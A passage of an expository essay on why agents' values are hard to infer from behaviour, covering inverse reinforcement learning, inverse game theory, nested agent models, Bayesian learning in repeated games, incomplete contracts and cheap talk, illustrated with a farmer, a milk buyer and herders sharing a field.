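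Goals are often the shortest way to describe what somebody does. "He wants milk and hates driving" accounts for his behaviour on many Fridays, including holidays and days when roads are closed, which a list of his movements would have to record one by one. The shortest program for his policy may therefore well contain his real goals. This weakens the claim that the realistic account is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer as a conjecture, but it doesn't break the tie. If the shortest description of the policy includes the buyer's goals, the account in which he has no goals can consist of that description plus its one instruction. The measure also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right answer happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann need only assume that a reasonable language can express operations like a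 change of sign briefly, which is hard to dispute.

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't reveal what it values either. An agent that minimises −*R* behaves the same as one that maximises *R* in every environment, and any new behaviour could also come from an agent that has no goals and follows a longer list of habits.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People do judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Heal's replication would be one source of such assumptions. If the farmer assumes the buyer reasons as she does, she has fixed the planner and can ask which values would make her drive to the farm if she were in his place.

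These assumptions vary from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a betting puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Two neighbours who watch the same milk buyer may therefore disagree about what he values.

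Programmers have to write such assumptions down. Most algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality or something like it, and Armstrong and Mindermann report that this explains several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does. But Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. If the buyer resolves every week to skip the bakery but stops there every Friday anyway, the algorithm has to infer that he wants the cakes more than he wants to skip them. Some researchers have built particular weaknesses into their models, such as short-sighted planning or a special impatience about the immediate future. Others have tried to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate say this has met significant practical difficulties.

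No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong it can be before the inferred values are badly wrong. Measuring that error by comparing rewards number by number is misleading. A reward function that gives the farm 0.01 and everything else 0 is numerically almost identical to one that gives the farm −0.01, yet the two lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore remove potential shaping, *S*′-redistribution and differences of scale before they compare two functions. A small resulting distance guarantees that acting on the wrong function loses little reward under the right one, and a large distance means that it could lose a lot.

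By this measure, the standard models are robust to some mistakes but very sensitive to others. Even a mild error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to results, can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. The buyer's round trip shows how. Suppose the farmer assumes the buyer's discount factor is 0.9. She can't tell whether he gets 900 for arriving at the farm and −1,000 for leaving it, or nothing for either. She has no reason to care, because the trip is worth 0 either way (with the large rewards, 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0). If his real discount factor is 0.91, the trip with the large rewards is worth 900 − 910 = −10, which would be enough to keep him at home.

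An observer can also be wrong about which options an agent has. The farmer may take the buyer's loyalty as a sign that he likes her milk, when he can't switch because the other dairy has a waiting list. Skalse and Abate report earlier findings that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference in some cases. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the errors in inference shrank as the model of the agent became more accurate. These results show what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does.

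### Two herders and a field

With several agents, each one's best action depends on what the others do, and the observer has to recover several evaluation functions from one joint pattern. Suppose a newcomer settles near a field that two herders could use, and always sees both of them keep their cattle off it. Each herder can keep off or graze. That makes four combinations and, with a payoff for each herder in each combination, eight unknown payoffs. If the pattern is an equilibrium, neither herder would gain by grazing while the other keeps off:

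*R*₁(off, off) ≥ *R*₁(graze, off)

*R*₂(off, off) ≥ *R*₂(off, graze)

Herder 1's action comes first in each bracket. The newcomer learns only these two inequalities. Four of the eight payoffs don't appear in them, so those four could have any value.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) makes this point with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if they cooperate but each can also hunt hares alone. The table applies the paper's payoffs to the field, with herder 1's payoff first.

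| Possible game | Both keep off | Only herder 2 grazes | Only herder 1 grazes | Both graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the other | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always keep off | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Avoid a clash | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each row satisfies both inequalities, so each fits everything the newcomer has seen. But if herder 2 started to graze, herder 1 would do best to graze too under the first row and to stay off under the other two. The bottom row also has two new equilibria, in each of which one herder grazes alone.

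The shortage of evidence gets worse as the group grows. With *n* herders and two actions each, there are *n* × 2^*n* payoffs, but a fixed pattern of behaviour gives only *n* inequalities. For ten herders, that is ten inequalities on 10,240 payoffs.

The missing payoffs include the ones the newcomer needs most. Suppose we add 100 to everything herder 1 receives on days when herder 2 grazes. Herder 1 would now be glad to see his neighbour's cattle in the field. But whatever herder 2 does, the addition doesn't change the difference in payoff between herder 1's own two options, so he behaves as before. His choices can show how he ranks his own actions given what the others do, but not how he ranks the others' actions. The farmer has the same difficulty with her fence. She wants to know what the milk buyer thinks of something she would do, but his choices can't show this because he has never had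 to choose whether she does it.

### What inverse game theory can recover

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what several players value from their behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study how hard it is to compute utilities that fit an observed correlated equilibrium. They impose a condition that excludes all-zero utilities and fixes the scale, then collect the inequalities that the equilibrium implies. They can combine inequalities from several games if the players' underlying values stay the same. For example, if the same drivers cross a town every morning and the council closes different roads on different days, each closure narrows the range of values that could explain their routes.

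The calculation is fast if the observer knows the structure of the game, including who affects whom. In a group of twenty people with two actions each, there are 2^20 (about a million) combinations of actions, and one person's utility could be different for each. If he cares only about his own action and those of three neighbours, the observer has just sixteen combinations to consider. But if the observer must infer the structure as well as the utilities, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The farmer has this harder problem if she doesn't know that the dog walker is the milk buyer's brother.

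A fast calculation still returns a set of possible answers. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest using the whole set to judge how confident to be in a model. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) instead selects one point inside the set, the incenter, to get utilities that are as robust as possible to the observed behaviour. This helps someone who needs one answer, but like Ng and Russell's rule, it can't make up for missing evidence.

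Another approach is to predict behaviour without deciding what the players value. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) introduced a method for doing this, and a longer version (2013) develops it further. The method assumes that the observer knows which features of an outcome could matter, such as the time, distance and number of junctions on a driver's route, but not how much weight the players give to each. A player's regret is how much it could have gained by acting differently. The method looks for a prediction with no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. Whatever the real weights are, players who want to keep regret low then have no reason to prefer the observed behaviour to the predicted one. Many predictions meet this condition, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond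 the evidence.

Waugh and colleagues tested this method on a simulated routing game and on data about hotel chains entering markets in Texas, and they show that it needs few observations. But it carries over to new games only if they resemble the old ones, and the farmer has to list the relevant features beforehand. She might list the length of the detour and the height of the fence, but not think to include that the buyer's father laid out the path.

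### Herders who sometimes lapse

Occasional lapses help an observer infer what agents value in groups, as they do with single agents. Freihaut and Ramponi consider players who mostly take the best action given the others' usual behaviour but sometimes take another. Let *x* be what a herder gains by grazing while the other keeps off, and *y* what he gains by grazing while the other grazes. If herder 2 keeps off on 89 per cent of days, the observer can calculate 0.89*x* + 0.11*y* from herder 1's rate of lapses and a known level of noise. Many pairs of *x* and *y* give this same average.

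In their example the two players have the same *x* and *y* but different levels of noise. Herder 1 keeps off on 78 per cent of days, so herder 2's lapses supply a second equation:

0.89*x* + 0.11*y* = −2.58

0.78*x* + 0.22*y* = −2.14

The solution is roughly *x* = −3 and *y* = 1. Grazing alone is a bad idea, but grazing becomes attractive once the other herder does it, as in the top row of the table. The newcomer can therefore rule out the other two rows, but only because she assumed that the herders have identical payoffs. If their payoffs may differ, as they may in a valley without shared norms, there are two equations for four unknowns.

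Even the complete solution leaves out how much herder 1 minds when herder 2 grazes, since both *x* and *y* compare herder 1's own options. Freihaut and Ramponi recover that part, up to an added constant, under stronger conditions. Each player's reward must be the sum of one amount that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's, and one player's gain must be the other's loss. Herder 1's dislike of herder 2's grazing then equals what herder 2 gains from it, which can be inferred from herder 2's own choices. Neighbours' interests are seldom exactly opposed, however. For example, the fence is worth 8 to the farmer, but the dog walker may not mind it.

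### Sanctions that nobody sees

The milk buyer can't choose whether the fence goes up, but he can choose how to respond. A boycott or an angry letter would show what he thinks of her act, which his shopping can't. Reactions are therefore the best evidence of how agents evaluate each other's actions. But sanctions are rare where they work well, so there are few reactions to observe there.

Suppose the grass in the field is worth 3 to herder 1, but if he grazed his cattle there, herder 2 would drive them off and herder 1 would lose 5. Grazing is then worth −2 to him, so he keeps off. Now suppose instead that herder 2 doesn't care, but the field is so boggy that cattle injure themselves, which also makes grazing worth −2. Herder 1 keeps off in both cases, so a newcomer can't tell from the empty field which one he is in. The difference matters if he has a few light-footed goats, which could safely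 graze the boggy field but would get him into trouble in the guarded one.

If an observer somehow learns that herder 1 fears a sanction, she has learned what he expects herder 2 to do, and he may be wrong. Herder 2 may have driven off some cattle twenty years ago but no longer care, and nobody will find out as long as everyone stays away.

In the two-buyer model, too, once the threat of a joint boycott deters the seller, an outsider sees good deliveries and regular payments. She would see the same if the seller were honest and no buyer would ever boycott anyone.

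The better a sanction deters, the longer an observer has to wait to see it. If the herders lapse one day in twenty, the newcomer can expect about eighteen lapses a year. If they lapse one day in a thousand, she can expect one in almost three years, and she has to be looking when it happens. Freihaut and Ramponi's estimate of how much data guarantees a good answer grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action, so going from one day in twenty to one in a thousand multiplies it by 50^4, or about six million. It also grows exponentially with the number of players. The estimate is an upper limit, and a cleverer method might need less data. But their procedure lets the observer sample every combination of actions equally often, including ones the players avoid, and a bystander can't do that.

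The few sanctions a newcomer witnesses may also be a poor sample, because people are probably most careful to avoid the acts that would bring the heaviest penalties. For example, she may get dozens of cold looks over muddy boots but never learn the penalty for selling a neighbour's cow.

The farmer could produce some of the missing evidence by stretching a rope across the path for a weekend to see who complains. This costs much less than a fence, and she might learn something from a single complaint that she has not learned from three years of Fridays. But the milk buyer may not mind a rope and still resent a fence. If he guesses that she is testing him, he may also exaggerate his objection to prevent the fence.

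## What happens when every agent is trying to predict the others?

If the milk buyer suspects that the rope is a test, how loudly he complains depends on what he thinks the farmer will conclude. To interpret his complaint, she needs a nested model, one of him that includes his model of her. Ann also used a nested model when she replicated Ben's reasoning, but she knew that Ben wanted to meet her. The farmer has to infer what the buyer wants while he is predicting what she will conclude about him.

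### Putting the other agent into the state of the world

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) shows how an agent can plan with nested models. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent in a world it cannot fully see. The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it after every action and observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under that belief.

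Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The player gains 10 if she opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if she opens the door to the tiger. She can also give up 1 to listen. She then hears a growl, which comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With one choice left, she should open a door only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other one. At 90 per cent, the expected payoff from opening is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as from listening. If she starts with no information about where the tiger is, one growl from the left makes her 85 per cent sure that it is there. A second makes her 97 per cent sure, and opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of about 6.7.

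In a two-player version with the same doors, the tiger moves to a random side whenever anyone opens one. If the second player opened a door between the two growls she heard, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. She is again only 85 per cent sure of its side, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of −6.5. Her best choice therefore depends on what he did, which depends on what he has heard and how much he dislikes meeting the tiger.

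An ordinary POMDP can represent the other player only as noise, for example by giving each door a fixed chance of opening on every turn. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, each state includes both the tiger's position and a model of the other player. The model may be a simple rule for predicting his actions, such as "he is equally likely to take any action". Or it may represent him as a rational agent with beliefs and a reward function, in which case she can calculate what he would do, much as Lewis proposed.

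Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that he has just heard his first growl and looks only one step ahead. If he is cautious, he has the same rewards as she does, so he listens again. If he is bold, a tiger costs him only 20, so he opens a door as soon as he is 63 per cent sure. She can also listen for creaking doors. If he listens, she hears silence 90 per cent of the time, and if he opens a door, she hears silence only 5 per cent of the time. Judging by the doors alone, silence raises the probability that he is cautious from 50 to 95 per cent, and a creak makes it about 90 per cent likely that he is bold. (The bold player is an addition to the original game.)

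She has learned something about his evaluation function from a single creak, but only because she had already assumed how he turns rewards into choices. The full update also has to keep track of what he learns. Leaving out her own action, which she knows, the probability she gives to a new state *s*′ and a new model *m*′ is proportional to

Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × *P*(*a* | *m*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × *P*(*m*′ | *m*, *a*, *s*′),

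where the sum runs over the old states *s*, the old models *m* and the other player's possible actions *a*. Her old belief is *b*. The next three factors are the probability that he acts in that way, the probability that the tiger ends up where *s*′ puts it, and the probability of what she observed, *o*. The last factor is the probability that he has changed from *m* to *m*′, and to calculate it she has to consider everything he might have heard and how he would revise his beliefs after hearing it.

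Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither player can see or directly alter the other's model, so she can change his beliefs only through things he can observe, as the farmer does when she puts up a rope. His beliefs change from turn to turn, but each model keeps its reward function, so she learns about his values only by moving probability between the candidates she started with. If she never considered that he might like tigers, no evidence will convince her that he does.

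### The cost of each layer

The other player may be modelling her as well, so the models can nest without end, as Ann's and Ben's replications could. Without a limit, a program can keep getting closer to the right beliefs and the best plan but never finish calculating them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite depth. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent models the others as level-0 agents or simple rules, and a level-2 agent can also model them as level-1 agents. The program solves level 0 first, then uses each level's predicted actions to solve the level above.

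Suppose the farmer deals with five neighbours and considers ten candidate models of each, where a candidate is one combination of values and beliefs. At depth one she has 50 models to solve. At depth two, each of those 50 imagined neighbours is predicting five people, one of whom is the farmer, and considers ten models of each, which makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 models. Depth three takes 125,000 models and depth four more than six million. In general, if an agent considers at most *M* models at each level, the work at depth *l* grows in proportion to *M*^*l*.

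Each of these models is a planning problem that may be very hard on its own. Even with a limited number of turns, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-hard problem of inferring who affects whom. With an unlimited number of turns, no program can solve every case.

The farmer can cut the number of models by a factor of 50 by dropping from depth three to depth two, or by a factor of eight by staying at depth three and halving the candidates for each neighbour. She can also work with a random sample. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses particle filtering, in which a limited number of sampled cases stand in for the full belief. Each case contains a model of the other agent, whose beliefs are also represented by samples. After an observation, the cases that made it likely gain weight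 and the others tend to drop out.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but the agent still has to compare a huge number of plans. The two-player tiger game has three actions and six possible observations, since each observation combines a growl from the left or right with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. A two-turn plan specifies a first action and a second action for each observation, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 plans. For three turns there are 3^43, or about 3 × 10^20. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz report that further approximation reduces this burden substantially but doesn't remove it.

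A sample of possible models can also miss an important one. If one model of the milk buyer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 200 will leave it out about four times in five. Leaving it out does no harm if it differs little from the rest, but it may be the model in which he takes her to court.

### How many layers do people use?

Lewis guessed that people rarely have expectations above about the fourth order. Experiments suggest they usually stop even earlier. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked players to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to reason like that chooses 22. If everyone continued this reasoning without end, they would all choose 0, the equilibrium.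 Players' first choices averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22.

Economists describe this with level-*k* models, in which a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others and a player at each higher level responds to the level just below. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. Such estimates depend on what researchers assume about level 0. They also don't show how many steps people can reason, because a player who can reason all the way to 0 may still choose 22 if she thinks the others can't.

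That player would be right, because an average of 37 makes the winning number about 25. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would lose. If most people reason one or two steps ahead, an agent dealing with them needs perhaps two or three layers, and deeper calculation is wasted or even harmful. This is a good reason to think shallow models will often be enough.

They don't solve the farmer's main problem, however. Everyone in the guessing game knew the others wanted to win, but she doesn't know what her neighbours want, so even at depth one she has 50 models to consider. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also warn that an agent with a finite depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

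How much such a failure matters depends on the game. In the guessing game, a player who is one level too shallow chooses 33 when 22 would be better. In matching pennies, she does the opposite of what she should. Two players each show a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If the matcher likes Heads, a mismatcher who knows this shows Tails. A matcher who expects that also shows Tails, and a mismatcher who expects that in turn shows Heads. Each time one player reasons a level further, the other's best choice reverses. In the only equilibrium, both players toss their coins.

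### Learning by watching

Agents who meet repeatedly might not need to reason through these layers, because each could learn the other's behaviour as a pattern. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can work. Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see everything that the others do. Each starts with a belief about the others' strategies, which are rules for what to do after any possible history of play. Each player updates this belief by Bayes' rule and always chooses what is best according to it.

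If each player's initial belief gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate and play comes to resemble an equilibrium. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

A small probability is enough because it limits how often a forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose the mismatcher shows Heads every day, and the matcher initially gives this strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. The matcher's initial probability for any run of Heads, however long, is then at least 1 in 1,000. Each day on which the matcher thinks Heads has no more than an even chance at least halves the probability of the run. Ten such days would bring it down to at most 1 in 1,024, which is below that minimum, so there can be at most nine.

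The players don't need to know each other's evaluation functions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) remark in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a player could not use that information anyway, because players in the theorem don't assume that others act optimally.

The theorem covers only forecasts of what actually happens. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that players can remain wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which is the kind of question the farmer has about the fence.

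### The strategy that nobody expected

The two farmers who share a ditch can have a grain of truth if they consider few enough strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example that fits them. Suppose each farmer thinks the other will clear her half until some unknown year, or until somebody shirks, and never again after that. The best response is to do the same, for some choice of year. Each farmer's strategy is therefore one that the other considered possible. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which means doing whatever the other did last year, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

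A longer list doesn't necessarily help, because no forecasting rule can succeed against every opponent. Nachbar describes how an opponent can defeat any rule in a game with two actions. The opponent shows Heads whenever the rule gives Heads a probability of one half or less, and Tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half every day. A player will therefore be unable to predict some strategies, whatever it believes. Prediction works only if the players are lucky enough, or alike enough, that nobody uses a strategy the others can't predict.

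Nachbar asks whether a reasonable list of strategies can meet two requirements. Players whose beliefs cover the list must be able to learn any strategy on it, and the best response to such beliefs must also be on the list. He also requires the list to be neutral, so that nobody can build the answer into it. A neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats the players and their actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with Heads and Tails swapped. It doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions to choose from, and if it contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a version that doesn't. He proves that in two-player games where neither player has a strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives, no neutral list meets both requirements if the players are impatient enough. For matching pennies and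 several other games, no neutral list does so however patient they are.

His example for matching pennies lists three strategies: always Heads, always Tails, and tossing the coin every day. Each player gives each strategy some probability. A few days of watching would tell them apart, but a player who wants to use what he learns needs a strategy that isn't on the list. A natural choice for the matcher is to show either side on the first day and then keep showing whatever the mismatcher showed that day. A natural choice for the mismatcher is to keep showing the opposite of the matcher's first coin.

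Suppose both show Heads on the first day. From then on, the matcher always shows Heads and the mismatcher always shows Tails. The mismatcher correctly concludes that the matcher always shows Heads. The matcher has seen Heads once and then only Tails, which rules out both constant strategies. He therefore concludes that the mismatcher is tossing a coin, and even after a thousand losses in a row he thinks he has an even chance of winning the next day.

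The general proof uses the same conflict. If the matcher's strategy doesn't randomise, the mismatcher has a strategy that beats it every day by working out which side it will show and showing the other. The matcher can think his own strategy is best only if he is so sure that the mismatcher isn't using this counter-strategy that he could never learn to predict it. But the counter-strategy is his own with the sides of the coin swapped, so a neutral list that contains one contains the other. Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best response, so are the versions of it that don't randomise. As Nachbar (1997) puts it, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the theorem to a wider set of conditions on beliefs.

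The problem can affect people who want the same thing. Suppose both players win when their coins match, and they have the same three-strategy beliefs as before. From the second day on, each plays whatever the other played on the first day. If one starts with Heads and the other with Tails, they swap on the second day and their coins never match, with each player convinced that the other is choosing by coin toss. Nachbar says that in practice one might expect them to find a way to talk.

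He claims only that rational learning from cautious beliefs can't rule out such failures, not that they are likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn the strategies on the list that are optimal to play. He shows that under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This is encouraging for neighbours, who usually gain from getting along, but less so for opponents who gain from surprising each other.

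### When tastes are private

Unlike Nachbar's players, who know the game they are playing, the players in Foster and Young's *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001) don't know each other's payoffs. This makes the result more relevant to a valley without shared norms. Foster and Young also place almost no restriction on what the players believe or how they learn.

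In their example, two players, A and B, play matching pennies for treats. If both show Heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show Tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows Heads and B shows Tails, A buys B a cola, and if A shows Tails and B shows Heads, A buys B a bag of crisps. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these.

Suppose A confidently expects Tails from B and so shows Tails. If B is also a good forecaster, B expects this and shows Heads, so A's forecast is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players choose a definite side. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is randomising, and a rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same.

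Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A showing Heads. Suppose B values getting the crisps at 1, getting the cola at 2, buying the ice cream at −2 and buying the milkshake at −3. Showing Heads is then worth −2*p* + (1 − *p*) to B, and showing Tails is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal only if *p* is 0.5. If B valued the cola at 2.1 instead, they would be equal at about 0.494, and B would show Tails every time if *p* were 0.5.

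B's forecast depends on B's initial beliefs and on what has happened so far. After ten days there are only finitely many possible histories, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If B's tastes are a random draw from a continuous range, the chance that any of these forecasts leaves B exactly indifferent between actions is zero. So B doesn't randomise, nor does A, and at least one of them is forecasting badly.

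This argument applies only to players who think only about today. Foster and Young add a step for patient players. Each player can get roughly zero on average by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs in each round add up to roughly zero, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would predict this and expect to win. Good forecasting would therefore require both to randomise for many days in a row, which again requires exact indifference, and this too has probability zero.

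The theorem covers two-player games that are close to zero-sum, in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise over all their actions. For almost all preferences, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Some forecasts can still succeed, since Foster and Young say only that predictions are substantially wrong for "a positive fraction of the time". Play can also look orderly to a bystander. If each player assumes that the other will stick to the frequencies seen so far, each side of the coin can come up about as often as in equilibrium, even though the players keep misjudging the next move.

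Foster and Young prove a weaker result for other kinds of games. If the uncertainty about payoffs has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, any game has some chance of turning out to be one in which prediction fails. That chance may be tiny, so we can infer little from the result about how often neighbours will fail to understand each other.

The theorem also assumes that the players' tastes are statistically independent, so A learns nothing about B's tastes from A's own. People who are alike in Heal's sense don't satisfy this assumption. The players also learn only by watching each other's actions, so A never asks B about milkshakes.

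### Agents that can predict their own kind

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Letting agents read each other's programs does not solve it if each agent runs the other's program to predict it, because the first then simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ends.

Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. Any program can query it about whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. That program may consult the oracle too, so the oracle's answers have to remain true after programs have acted on them. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability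 is exactly *p*. It therefore answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is false. The program resembles a matching-pennies player whose opponent can read its mind.

Leike and colleagues then consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, and best responses to a very wide range of beliefs about the class. An agent with such beliefs has a grain of truth even when the others are, in the words of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), "Bayesian agents of equal power". Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game, rational players who believe that the others' strategies come from this class end up playing very close to an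 equilibrium, even in matching pennies.

This does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions with probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues assume payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a continuous random draw has zero probability of producing one.

A serious drawback of this solution is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce a series of approximations that get arbitrarily close to one, but it can't determine at any point how close the current approximation is. The players also have to use the same oracle. The definition leaves some of an oracle's answers open, such as those about programs that never finish, so two players with different oracles could make different predictions about the same program. Agents without shared norms would therefore still need to share an oracle, which has a role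 rather like that of Hadfield and Weingast's common classification.

Even an agent with a grain of truth may not learn if it has to discover the rules of the game as well as the other players' strategies. Leike and colleagues explain that a rational agent will avoid an action if it thinks one mistake could cause a permanent loss, so it may never find out that the action was safe. A farmer who believes that building a fence could lose her the milk buyer for good will not build one, so she will keep believing this even if it is false. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Such agents explore enough to get close to an equilibrium eventually, but a farmer using this method would sometimes build a fence she expected to regret.

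*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent's uncertainty about itself. It describes agents that predict their own future actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to understand. Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to learn about others that run similar algorithms. The paper shows that this allows forms of cooperation that are impossible for agents who regard their own choices as separate from the world. It also proves that idealised versions of these agents, which start by giving some probability to every computable hypothesis, can form consistent predictions of one another at every depth of nesting.

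As with Heal's replication, likeness in reasoning is not enough, because agents that run similar algorithms can still have different evaluation functions.

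## Why can agents not simply tell one another what they value?

The farmer could avoid much of this modelling by asking the milk buyer what he thinks of the fence. People often do this, and it often works. But the buyer may be unable to put his evaluation function into words, or he may gain by misstating it. Even an honest answer is of limited use to the farmer if she can't tell that it is honest.

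### What a statement leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a reward function for a machine to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but real contracts hardly ever do. Even when a contract looks complete, such as "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200", the parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Some gaps remain because nobody thought of the case, and others because covering it would cost too much or no court could verify what happened.

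A statement of values has similar gaps. Suppose the milk buyer says he doesn't mind a fence as long as he can still get through, so the farmer puts in a gate. The buyer hasn't said whether she may lock it at night or keep a bull behind it, and he may not have considered either. He may not even form some opinions until his circumstances change, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

People usually fill such gaps using shared norms and law. If someone hires a mover to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in her way, she walks around it, although her contract covers only boxes. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a general rule against disturbing things wouldn't fix this, because the right action depends on the setting. The boxes may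 hold medical equipment that patients need so urgently that nobody cares about the vase. Or the patients may consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will harm their recovery. In a valley without shared norms, the farmer can't fill gaps this way, so the buyer would have to spell out far more.

More words don't always help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) describes a student asking an AI system that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts, and all three fit the instruction. Asking good questions also requires already having some idea of what the other agent might value. The farmer won't ask whether it matters who laid out the path unless she suspects that it might.

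A partial statement can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers' pay. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better. Similarly, if the buyer mentions only the width of the path, the farmer may keep it wide but let it turn to mud.

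Sometimes a party leaves a gap in a contract on purpose. Suppose the buyer would lose his largest customer if the milk came late even once. He could ask for a clause about lateness, but asking would show the farmer how much he depends on her, and she might raise the price.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, it doesn't bind the sender, and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can reveal when the sender's and listener's interests differ.

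Suppose the farmer will build a replacement path and has to decide how many hours to spend on it. She wants to match the work to how much the buyer needs a path, which only he knows. Her ideal number of hours is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and his is always 10 hours more. Each cares only about how far the actual hours are from their own ideal.

If she took him at his word, he would overstate the number by 10. If she expected this and subtracted 10, he would overstate it by 20. So he can't credibly tell her an exact number. But he can credibly say "a little" or "a lot" if she answers the first with 15 hours and the second with 65. When her ideal number is 30, his is 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he is indifferent between the two messages. Below 30 he prefers to say "a little", and above 30 he prefers "a lot". He therefore honestly tells her which side of 30 her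 ideal number is on, and she responds with the middle of that range.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in games like this the sender reveals a range, never the exact value. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more ranges the sender can distinguish. If the buyer wanted only 1 extra hour, he could distinguish up to seven ranges, but if he wanted 25 or more, he could tell the farmer nothing useful. Even the two-range message works only because the farmer already knows one fact about the buyer's evaluation function, that he wants 10 extra hours.

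### A buyer and a seller

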